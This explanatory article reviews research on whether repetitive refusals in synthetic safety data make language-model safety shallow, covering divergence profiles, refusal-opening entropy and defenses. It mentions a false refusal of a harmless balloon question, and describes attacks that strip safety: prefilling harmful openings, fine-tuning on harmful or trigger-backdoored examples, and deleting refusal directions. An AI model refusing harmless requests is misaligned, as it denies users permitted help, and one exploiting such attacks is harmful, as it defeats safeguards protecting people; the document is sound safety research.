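# Templated refusals in synthetic safety data and the concentration of safety on a response's opening tokens

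## What is the claim about stock refusals?

A stock refusal, or templated refusal, is a reply in which a language model declines a request in wording that recurs, with little change, across many other replies, such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with crime, weapons and other harms, largely by showing them examples of refusals, many of which other models wrote. Several research groups have argued that these examples are so repetitive that the model learns a way to begin a refusal instead of learning to judge what the request asks for. If they are right, developers can fix part of the problem by rewriting the refusals in a dataset and leaving everything else alone, but if they are wrong, this will only vary the wording of the model's refusals and leave the weakness in place.

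### How a model writes, and how it comes to refuse

Language models read and write tokens, the short pieces into which a separate program, the tokenizer, splits text. Many tokens are whole words and others are parts of words or punctuation marks, so "I cannot" takes up only two or three. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in for the next round. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn raw language models into assistants, writes the probability of a whole sequence as the product of these single steps. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, that gives

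$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each factor depends on the prompt and also on the model's own earlier output, and ordinary generation never goes back to change a token. The first words of a reply therefore steer the rest. After "I cannot", a refusal is the natural way to go on. After a cheerful phrase of agreement, an answer is.

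A model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in a vast body of mostly web text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. Lambert gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplied the right name, then went on to write about executive orders and an international convention on plant varieties. Post-training turns the base model into an aligned model, which answers questions and refuses harmful ones. Three post-training methods matter here, and the refusals they use come from different sources.

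Supervised fine-tuning shows the model finished examples, each a prompt with a response, and raises the probability of that response. For a harmful prompt $x$ and a refusal $r$, training pushes down the quantity

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

so the first token of the refusal and the hundredth each contribute a term of their own. Somebody has to write the refusals, and often a model does. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, took 3,000 harmful instructions from the public collection BeaverTails and had GPT-3.5-turbo write the safe responses. The safety data in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) pairs toxic prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published, with refusals from GPT-4o. Training examples like these, in which a model and not a person wrote the safe response to a harmful or borderline prompt,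 are synthetic safety data.

Preference optimisation works on two responses to the same prompt, a chosen one and a rejected one. In safety training a refusal $r$ typically takes the chosen place and a harmful answer $h$ the rejected place. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. In the form that Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give it, the loss for one such pair is

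$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(r\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(r\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(h\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer, measured against the base model's probabilities. DPO compares whole responses, but a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the training signal divides among the tokens, and some can receive far more of it than others.

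Models also supply much of this material. Lambert reports that in most of the popular preference datasets, a strong model rates the outputs of other models and picks the winner. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah et al., 2026) samples candidate responses from the model being trained and uses two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, to choose which to prefer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produces its own training material. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores individual responses. The language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model learns from its own refusals rather than from supplied examples, training strengthens whichever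 refusals it already tends to produce, so an opening that is common early on can become more common. Anthropic's Constitutional AI combines example-based training with this method. A model revises its own answers to fit a list of written principles, developers fine-tune on the revised answers, and a model then compares responses in place of people.

### The parts of a refusal

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) quotes a safety-tuned model's reply to a user who asks how to blow up a balloon. The reply begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information on how to do anything" that might cause harm, then recommends following safety guidelines and handling balloons with caution. The request is harmless, so this is a false refusal, but it has the usual structure of a stock refusal.

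The first few tokens of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", are the refusal opening. The refusal statement is the whole sentence that declines, including the opening. The rationale comes next and explains why the model declines. Some refusals have no rationale, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) labels these "bare" in its taxonomy.

Each part of a refusal can be stock or specific to the request. Kim and Kim illustrate this with two rationales for refusing a request about counterfeit money. One names counterfeiting and says that it is illegal. The other mentions only "this kind of behavior" and could follow almost any harmful request unchanged. A dataset may therefore have varied explanations after identical openings, or many different apologies before the same paragraph about legal consequences. The claim about stock refusals is mainly about openings, though some of its defenders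 extend it to the whole reply.

### Shallow safety alignment and the four links

Shallow safety alignment is safety training that changes the model's behaviour mainly over its first few output tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and use simple arithmetic to show how a shallow change can look like a deep one. The probability of a harmful response $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token, $P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$. Training can bring the product to zero by bringing the first factor to zero while the second stays at one. Such a model never gives the harmful answer in normal use, but it would complete that answer with certainty if something else supplied the first token. Lyu and colleagues formalise the idea with two conditions.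 The aligned model's next-token probabilities match those of the safety data up to some early position, and they barely differ from the base model's beyond some later position.

Nothing in that definition mentions wording. It describes where in a response training has left its mark, and the claim about stock refusals adds a cause and a remedy. It has four links:

- (A) Synthetic safety data repeats a few refusal openings.
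- (B) Training on that data confines the change in the model to the opening tokens.
- (C) The model therefore learns a style set off at the start of a response, and its safety fails when the start is different.
- (D) Varying the wording of refusals would make safety sturdier.

Few authors assert all four, though Zhang and colleagues come close in the fullest recent statement of the claim. They describe stock refusals as an "outlier mode" of the model's output, meaning that the refusals have high perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model) compared with the model's replies to harmless prompts, and that they hardly depend on the prompt, so very different harmful requests get nearly the same reply. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model learns such a pattern quickly and loses it quickly with further training, and they propose replacing stock refusals with natural ones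 that respond to the particular request.

A rival account does not depend on the wording of refusals. A base model can already finish a refusal once one has begun, an example of what Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency (the tendency to continue whatever line a response has taken). On this account, training needs to change only the start of the response, whatever its wording.

### What would count as evidence

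Each link can be true or false whatever the others are, and each needs its own kind of test.

One can check whether safety data repeats its openings (A) by counting how many refusals begin with the same words, or by measuring the variety of the text as a whole. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure overall variety using token entropy, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the text, and the share of distinct two-word sequences. They measure the responses on their own as well as together with the prompts, because the fine-tuning loss covers only the response and varied prompts can hide repetitive replies. These measurements don't show what the repetition does to a model. They also don't show that machine authorship causes it, which would require a comparison with refusals that people wrote.

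For the confinement of change to the opening tokens (B), the basic instrument is the divergence profile. The experimenter gives a base model and its aligned version the same prompt and the same partial response, and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

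$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A profile that is high at the start and low afterwards indicates shallow alignment, but it does not show that repetition is the cause, as the claim holds. Supporting the claim requires training otherwise identical models on repeated and on varied refusals and comparing their profiles. The rival account predicts that both models would be shallowly aligned.

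The position of refusals is another possible cause, which complicates the comparison. Yuan and colleagues describe a "refusal position bias" in safety data, in which words such as "Sorry" and "I apologize" come within the first few tokens of a safe response. A dataset could contain a thousand different refusals and still put every one of them at the start. Qi and colleagues give a similar explanation for shallow safety, which also doesn't depend on refusals being worded alike. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning do not naturally begin to help with something harmful and then break off to refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what it would write after one.

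Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* that models may rely on stereotyped openings such as "I cannot" instead of principles that hold throughout the response. This is the idea of a style triggered at the start (C). The obvious test is prefilling, in which the experimenter fixes the first tokens of the response, lets the model continue, and records the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A high rate shows that safety depends on how the response starts. It doesn't by itself show that the cause is a learned style, because the model would also follow a harmful opening under the rival account.

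Evidence about style has to come from what triggers a refusal. Kim and Kim distinguish two signals in a prompt, its meaning and its surface wording, and suspect that stock refusal statements tie refusal to the wording. A model with that fault would refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, as the one in the balloon example did. False refusals are therefore relevant to this link even though no attacker is involved.

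Testing the proposal that varied wording would make safety sturdier (D) requires an intervention that keeps the harmful prompts the same, changes the refusals, and measures the resulting models. "Sturdier" may mean that the model still refuses after a prefilled opening. For Zhang and colleagues, it means that refusals survive later fine-tuning on other tasks. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, considers a third threat, in which someone with access to a model's internal activations deletes the part that controls refusal, and proposes that diverse openings would spread refusal out and make it harder to delete. Varied wording could help against one of these threats and do nothing against another. It could even make refusal harder to delete while leaving the divergence profile as shallow as before.

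Researchers also disagree about whether stock refusals make models more or less safe. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (2024) argues that a uniform, standardised set of refusal patterns makes them more secure. The question is hard to test because a refusal rewritten to sound natural is usually longer than the stock one and contains more detail about the request. If a model trained on the rewritten refusals does better, the improvement may come from the added length or detail rather than the variety.

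## How repetitive are refusals in safety data, and why?

The claim that synthetic safety data repeats a few refusal openings is about training data, but the highest counts of repeated openings come from replies that trained models write. Those replies can be more uniform than the examples the models learned from, so counting them doesn't show how repetitive the training data is.

### Openings in model replies

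Qi and colleagues gave two chat models the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harmful use, and counted how the replies began. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Among Gemma's refusals alone, the share was probably almost 99%, because an automatic judge rated about 2% of its replies to the benchmark harmful, and a harmful reply is unlikely to begin with "I am unable".

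Both models are small and more than two years old, so the counts don't show how uniformly the large models of 2025 and 2026 refuse. A newer small model, OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, shows a similar tendency. Labunets describes "I" as a common first token of its refusals. One shared token is weaker evidence of repetition than a shared phrase, because "I can't", "I won't" and "I have to say no" all begin with "I".

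### Measuring variety

The share of one phrase depends on which phrase a researcher decides to count. Shannon entropy takes in every opening at once. If opening $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the refusals, their entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If every refusal in a dataset begins the same way, the entropy of the openings is zero. If three openings have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their entropy terms are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to 1.16 bits. Sixteen equally common openings have an entropy of 4 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common openings that would have the same entropy, which is about 2.2 for the three unequal openings.

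For the Gemma count, the formula gives between 0.21 and 0.33 bits. The entropy is lowest if the other 11 replies all began the same way and highest if each began differently. For Llama-2-7B-Chat the range is wider, from 0.24 to 1.35 bits, because Qi and colleagues report one combined share for "I cannot" and "I apologize". A set of $n$ refusals cannot have more than $\log_2 n$ bits, so 16 refusals cannot exceed 4 bits even if each begins differently, and a fair comparison of two datasets needs samples of equal size.

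Labunets uses another measure, which depends only on the most common first token. Imagine a table with a row for each refusal and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 under the token that begins the refusal and a 0 everywhere else. The stable rank of such a table is the sum of its squared singular values (the strengths of its separate directions) divided by the largest of them. Here no two columns have a 1 in the same row, so the squared singular values are simply the counts of each first token. For $N$ refusals, of which $c_{\max}$ begin with the most common token,

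$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{p_{\max}}$$

The stable rank depends only on the share of the most common first token. It is 1.43 if that share is 0.7, and 16 if sixteen tokens are equally common. In the first case, it stays at 1.43 whether the other 30% of refusals all begin with one token or are divided equally among thirty, while the entropy rises from 0.88 bits with one token to 2.35 bits with thirty.

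Entropy can also describe a model instead of a collection of texts. Kim and Kim compute the entropy of a model's probabilities for the first token after a given prompt, then average the result over 250 prompts. That average can be close to zero for a model that opens its replies in many ways, as long as the prompt determines the opening. The entropy of all the first tokens pooled together has two parts:

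$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the first token. The term $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy of the first token given the prompt, averaged over prompts, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much the first token depends on the prompt. Both are low for a model with a stock refusal, because it puts most of its probability on one first token and that token is the same whatever the request.

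### Openings in the training data

Kim and Kim counted templated refusals in one public dataset, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs. Using a list of refusal phrases from earlier research, they searched for responses that begin with one of the phrases and go on to an explanation. They found 1,922 among the 2,163 responses (89%) and 222 in a random sample of 256 (87%).

Most responses in this dataset therefore start with a recognisable refusal and then give the reason for it. The count is less informative about how repetitive these refusals are, because a response qualified if it matched any phrase on the list, and Kim and Kim do not break the total down by phrase. If all 1,922 responses opened with the same phrase, the entropy of their openings would be zero. If ten phrases were equally common, it would be 3.3 bits, not far below the 4 bits for sixteen equally common openings. Some of the other 241 responses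 may also be refusals, because the count leaves out refusals that use unlisted words or give no explanation.

A count of about two thousand responses cannot show how repetitive refusals are in larger collections such as WildJailbreak and BeaverTails, which have different authors and different sources of responses. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) is a broader audit, but it sorts refusals by reason and does not count their openings. It covers 8,650 refusals from public datasets that developers use for fine-tuning and preference training. Its 16 categories include things a model should not do, such as helping with a crime, and things it cannot do, such as drawing a picture. More than half of the refusals, 4,894, came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Another 1,315 came from OpenOrca, whose answers were written by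 OpenAI's models. Much of the audited text is therefore machine-written, but only part of it is safety data.

von Recum and colleagues report several clusters of very similar items in their collection, and they complain that models often refuse in one short sentence without giving a reason. The lack of reasons made the refusals hard to sort. When four people independently labelled a set of 501, all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases, although the researchers had picked that set for its diversity and it contained more odd cases than a random sample would.

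These observations are consistent with stock refusals, but the search method may have exaggerated the similarity. The researchers started with a few known refusals, converted every text into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and looked for texts whose embeddings were close to the average for the known refusals. A language model checked the candidates, and the researchers repeated the search with the enlarged set. This method easily finds refusals that resemble the known ones and tends to miss unusual ones.

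### How a pipeline narrows the wording

Repetition can arise unintentionally. A developer who needs several thousand refusals can generate them all with a single aligned model, the teacher, whose most common opening then becomes the dataset's. If Gemma-7B-IT were the teacher, about 97% of the examples would by default begin with the same three words.

Generation settings can narrow the wording further. A temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a value below 1 favours tokens that are already likely. If a teacher gives three openings probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after every harmful prompt, the entropy of its openings at a temperature of 1 is 1.16 bits, as in the earlier example. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and the entropy falls to 0.51 bits. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely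 token, every refusal begins the same way.

Developers also need to filter what the teacher writes, since a teacher sometimes complies with the harmful request. A simple way to recognise a refusal is to look for set phrases, as Kim and Kim did for their count. That is reasonable for counting, but a filter that keeps only matching responses also throws out good refusals that are worded differently. For example, if 60% of a teacher's refusals begin with a phrase on the list and 40% decline in other words, every refusal left after filtering begins with a listed phrase. Using a language model as the judge, as von Recum and colleagues did to check their candidates, avoids this loss.

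Written rules about form and tone have a similar effect. To make their experimental conditions comparable, Kim and Kim had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite 256 safety responses for training into a common format, with one concise refusal followed by at least two sentences of rationale. A developer who tells a teacher model to apologise briefly and avoid lecturing would get some of the same uniformity without intending it, because few sentences satisfy that instruction.

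Some researchers do without a teacher and draw refusals from a short list. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on small sets of 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training), with two harmless prompts for each harmful one. For every harmful prompt they picked a response at random from 20 fixed refusals, to keep the model from overfitting to a single pattern. The list includes "I can't assist with that", "I must decline that request" and "That's not a request I can process or fulfill". How much variety it provides depends on how much of each refusal one compares:

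| Part of the refusal | Different versions | Share of the most common | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole refusal | 20 | 5% | 4.32 bits |
| First two words | 9 | 20% | 2.97 bits |
| First word, with "I'm" as "I" and "That's" as "That" | 2 | 85% | 0.61 bits |

Seventeen of the 20 refusals begin with "I" and the other three with "That". Tokenizers commonly split "I'm" after the "I", so the last row is a fair guide to the first token. By that measure, 20 refusals drawn uniformly are less varied than three openings with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The random draw also makes the wording independent of the request, so the mutual information between prompt and opening is zero by design. Kang and colleagues were comparing ways to choose the harmful prompts and used the same list in every condition, so their results can't show whether 20 refusals work better than one.

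Repeated openings in safety data affect how a model begins its responses. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instruction examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the safety responses between versions. In one version, each response gave a refusal statement and then a rationale. Another left out the statement, so a response might begin "Counterfeiting money is illegal". Llama-3.1-8B had lower average first-token entropy on harmful prompts after training with the refusal statements, which means the statements made it more certain about how to begin.

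### Do people write more varied refusals?

The claim about synthetic data implies that people would write more varied refusals, and they can when they try. Kim and Kim wrote 15 refusal statements by hand in formal, concise, empathetic and other styles, with openings such as "Regrettably" and "According to my safety guidelines". Labunets collected by hand a pool of refusals with up to 16 different first tokens, which would give 4 bits of first-token entropy if they were used equally often. But these researchers wanted variety, so their lists aren't evidence of how hired writers refuse when they produce hundreds of examples under a style guide.

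The audit by von Recum and colleagues provides little evidence on whether people write less repetitive refusals than models. It includes only 27 refusals from Databricks' Dolly dataset, which the company's employees wrote. A fair test would give people and a model the same harmful prompts and instructions, then compare the entropy of their openings at equal sample sizes. If people were as repetitive as models, the cause would be the instructions or the task, and hiring human writers would not fix it.

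Models can also produce varied refusals when asked to. von Recum and colleagues generated 104,000 synthetic refusals to train a classifier, then paraphrased them and made them softer, shorter, longer or more empathetic in separate versions. Combined with 14 ways of altering the prompts, this gave about 7.17 million examples. They did not measure how the openings varied, and they warn that language models have trouble reproducing the range of real language because they strongly favour grammatical, well-formed sentences.

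### Varied data and a uniform model

Labunets provides evidence that repetitive data is not the only source of repetitive refusals. In a study of how easily refusal can be removed from inside a model, Labunets used WildJailbreak, a large public set of synthetic safety data, to build nine sets of 80 harmful prompts that OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct refuses. The WildJailbreak responses all began with the same token in the least varied set and with 16 different tokens in the most varied. The stable rank of these first tokens, a measure of their variety, rose sharply from the least varied set to the most varied, while that of the first tokens in the model's own refusals stayed much lower.

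Labunets chose the sets for the variety of their openings, so the result does not measure how varied WildJailbreak is as a whole. A dataset with many thousands of responses could supply 80 varied refusals even if most of the rest began with "I". The comparison does show that WildJailbreak contains refusals with many different openings, and that OLMo's responses to the same prompts have far fewer different openings.

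One possible explanation is that the model learned the variety but greedy decoding hid it. Suppose the training refusals use three openings, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and nothing in the prompt indicates which one will be used. The supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model assigns exactly those probabilities, so a perfectly trained model has 1.16 bits of entropy at the first token. Under greedy decoding, this model opens every refusal with the most common phrase.

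Later training could also have narrowed the wording. OLMo went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, which can make a common opening even more common. The comparison also does not trace OLMo's refusals to WildJailbreak, so OLMo may have learned them mainly from other data.

Researchers could separate these explanations with the versions of OLMo that the Allen Institute released after each training stage. They could sample refusals at a temperature of 1 to remove the effect of greedy decoding, then compare the entropy of the openings across stages to see where any narrowing happened. If greedy decoding is responsible, rewriting refusals to make the training data more varied could change the model's probabilities while users kept seeing the same few words. If DPO or reinforcement learning is responsible, variety in the fine-tuning data might be lost in later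 training.

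## Where in a response does safety training change the model?

If training on stock refusals mainly changes how a model starts its replies, the predictions of an aligned model and its base version should differ greatly for the first few tokens of a response and very little for later ones. Researchers check this with a divergence profile, which measures the difference at each token position.

### Computing a divergence profile

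For a prompt $x$ and a finished response $y$ whose first $t-1$ tokens are $y_{<t}$, the KL divergence at position $t$ is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \ln \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Both models process the same text and generate none of their own, so a difference at position 20 can't come from their replies having diverged earlier. The profile is the average of $D_t$ over many prompts, plotted against $t$.

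Suppose that only two tokens are possible at each position, one that refuses and one that complies. At position 1 the aligned model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.05:

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} = 2.65 \text{ nats}$$

At position 20 the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50:

$$0.55 \ln\frac{0.55}{0.50} + 0.45 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.50} = 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

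The first value is about 530 times the second. An intermediate case helps in reading published curves: 0.95 against 0.50 gives 0.49 nats.

### Aligned models against their base models

Qi and colleagues published the best-known profile of divergence by token position in 2024. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, then fed these answers to two pairs of models, Llama-2-7B with its chat version and Gemma-7B with its instruction-tuned version. In both pairs, the two models' next-token predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. So once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model does.

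Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training spends most of its "budget" of divergence on the opening. The idea of a budget has an exact meaning when the response comes from the aligned model itself, because the values at each position then add up, on average, to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{aligned}}}\Big[\sum_t D_t\Big] = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

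The harmful answers came from a third model, so the identity does not apply to this profile. Even where it does apply, the share of the budget depends on the area under the curve as well as the height of its peak.

A newer paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI. The divergence per token was again highest at the start, at about 1.8 nats, and fell to about 0.5. But 0.5 nats is still a considerable disagreement, roughly what the two-outcome example gives for 0.95 against 0.50. The later tokens can therefore add more to the total divergence than the opening does. If the first five tokens of a 100-token response had 1.8 nats each and the other 95 had 0.5, the opening would account for 9 nats and the rest for 47.5.

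*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also finds an effect well beyond the opening, using a different measure. At each position in 200 unsafe responses, it subtracts the log probability that the aligned model gives the next token from the log probability that the unaligned model gives it. Between positions 20 and 100, this difference averaged 3.3 for models trained with the baseline method, which means that the aligned model typically gives an unsafe token about one twenty-seventh of the probability that the unaligned model gives it. A few heavily suppressed tokens could account for much of that average, so it doesn't show that the aligned model makes unsafe tokens less likely at every position. The paper's proposed training method raised the average to 9.0.

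Qi and colleagues found that the divergence reaches further into the response in models that learn to recover from a harmful opening. Ma, Liu and colleagues report the same in *ShallowDefend* (2026) for models that learn to assess a request before answering it.

### Fine-tuning changes the opening first

Qi and colleagues also examined how further training removes a model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers, in batches of 64. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the HEx-PHI prompts. The rate rose to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

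Three per-token measurements were highest at the first few tokens of the response: the loss on the training answers, the size of the gradient from that loss, and the divergence between the fine-tuned model and the aligned model it started from. The divergence was computed on replies that the fine-tuned model had written.

The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. If the aligned model gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. After that opening, the model may give the next harmful token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The gradient on the token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) has size $1-p$, which is 0.999 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Fine-tuning on harmful examples therefore produces the largest gradients at the opening, where the aligned model differs most from those examples.

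If losing the opening is what makes the model unsafe, then keeping the opening fixed during fine-tuning should keep the model safe. Qi and colleagues tested this with a loss that restrains each position separately:

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the one in the DPO loss. The gradient of $L$ is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with a weight at each position:

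$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Each training token's weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely than it was in the aligned model. A larger $\beta_t$ makes the weight shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four, and 0.89 after that. The model can therefore keep learning the later tokens while its predictions for the opening tokens stay close to the aligned model's.

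For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the percentages of harmful answers were as follows:

| Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Examples that present the model as absolutely obedient | 0 | 79.5 | 8.1 |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 1.7 | 90.9 | 10.9 |
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
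| Database queries (SQL Create Context) | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The constraint reduced performance only slightly on the harmless tasks, except for mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, it reduced the rate after training on harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9%. This is stronger evidence that the opening matters than a profile is, because the researchers intervened on the opening. It doesn't show whether stock wording matters, because the constraint preserves whatever opening the aligned model already had.

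The constrained loss did less well in later tests. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, included it as a baseline when they fine-tuned newer models on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, the constraint reduced the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, only from 94.5% to 80.0%. Accuracy was 56.0%, about the same as before fine-tuning, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 81.7%. The constraint did better with news classification, cutting the harmful rate from 95.0% to 45.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, it cut the rate from 87.0% to 78.5%.

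Wang and colleagues also used a different setting, with three passes through the data in batches of two, or 7,500 steps. Small changes to the opening may add up over that many steps. Training on their harmful examples also kept changing the model's predictions for later tokens, which the loss barely restrains. The results suggest that constraining the first five tokens can preserve safety through a short attack but does not guarantee it through a long one.

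### Position or wording?

A peak at the start of a profile could reflect the position itself or the words that tend to come there. To separate the two, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a copy of itself that has an instruction to refuse in its prompt. The comparison uses 500 replies to harmful prompts, which the model wrote without the instruction. The KL divergence between the two, averaged over both directions, peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about the thirtieth.

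They then grouped the positions by the token that came next in the reply and split each token's average divergence into two parts. The position baseline is the divergence expected from where the token occurs, and the remainder is what position does not explain. Suppose a token occurs three times at position 1, where the average divergence over all replies is 4 nats, and once at position 9, where the average is 1 nat. Its baseline is $(4+4+4+1)/4 = 3.25$ nats. If the divergence at those four places averages 7 nats, the remainder is 3.75 nats.

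Fu and colleagues plotted the ten tokens with the highest average divergence among those that occurred at least 15 times. These tokens include words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and markers of a formatted document, such as "Title". For these tokens, the remainder was larger than the position baseline, so their early position does not fully explain the divergence.

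The remainder is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, choosing the ten tokens with the highest divergence favours those with large remainders. Second, at position 1 the models' only input is the prompt, so the divergence there does not depend on which token comes next. A large remainder for "Sure" at that position therefore reflects the prompts that led the model to write "Sure", not an effect of the word. The comparison also measures the effect of an instruction, which may differ from that of safety training.

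Wang and colleagues looked for the tokens whose probabilities rise most from a base model to its aligned version. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful questions from WildJailbreak, then ran both it and the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on those replies. At each position, they subtracted the base model's probability for every token in the vocabulary from the aligned model's. They averaged these differences over all positions and replies, and called the 50 tokens with the largest averages safety tokens. The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Several of these appear in stock refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide".

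The method is sensitive to repetition. If an aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 at the start of every refusal and the base model gives it 0.15, the token gains 0.80. If the aligned model divided the same 0.95 evenly among 16 openings, each would have about 0.06, and none would stand out. Repetitive refusals would therefore produce a short list of safety tokens, but Wang and colleagues did not compare their list with one from a model trained on varied refusals.

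To see whether the tokens matter, they changed the scores of all 50 at every step while the base model answered harmful prompts:

| Change to the 50 tokens | Harmful answers, safety tokens | Harmful answers, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raise their scores by 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block them completely | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Raising a token's score by 5 multiplies its odds relative to an unchanged token by about 148, so the base model probably produced refusals, or at least fragments of them. The random tokens are a weak control for fragments, because most tokens are so unlikely at any given point that the same increase would barely change the text. Blocking the safety tokens had a much smaller effect, and the base model still gave harmless answers to 58.5% of the prompts. The experiment shows that a few words are enough to steer a model into refusing, but it is weaker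 evidence that safe behaviour depends on them.

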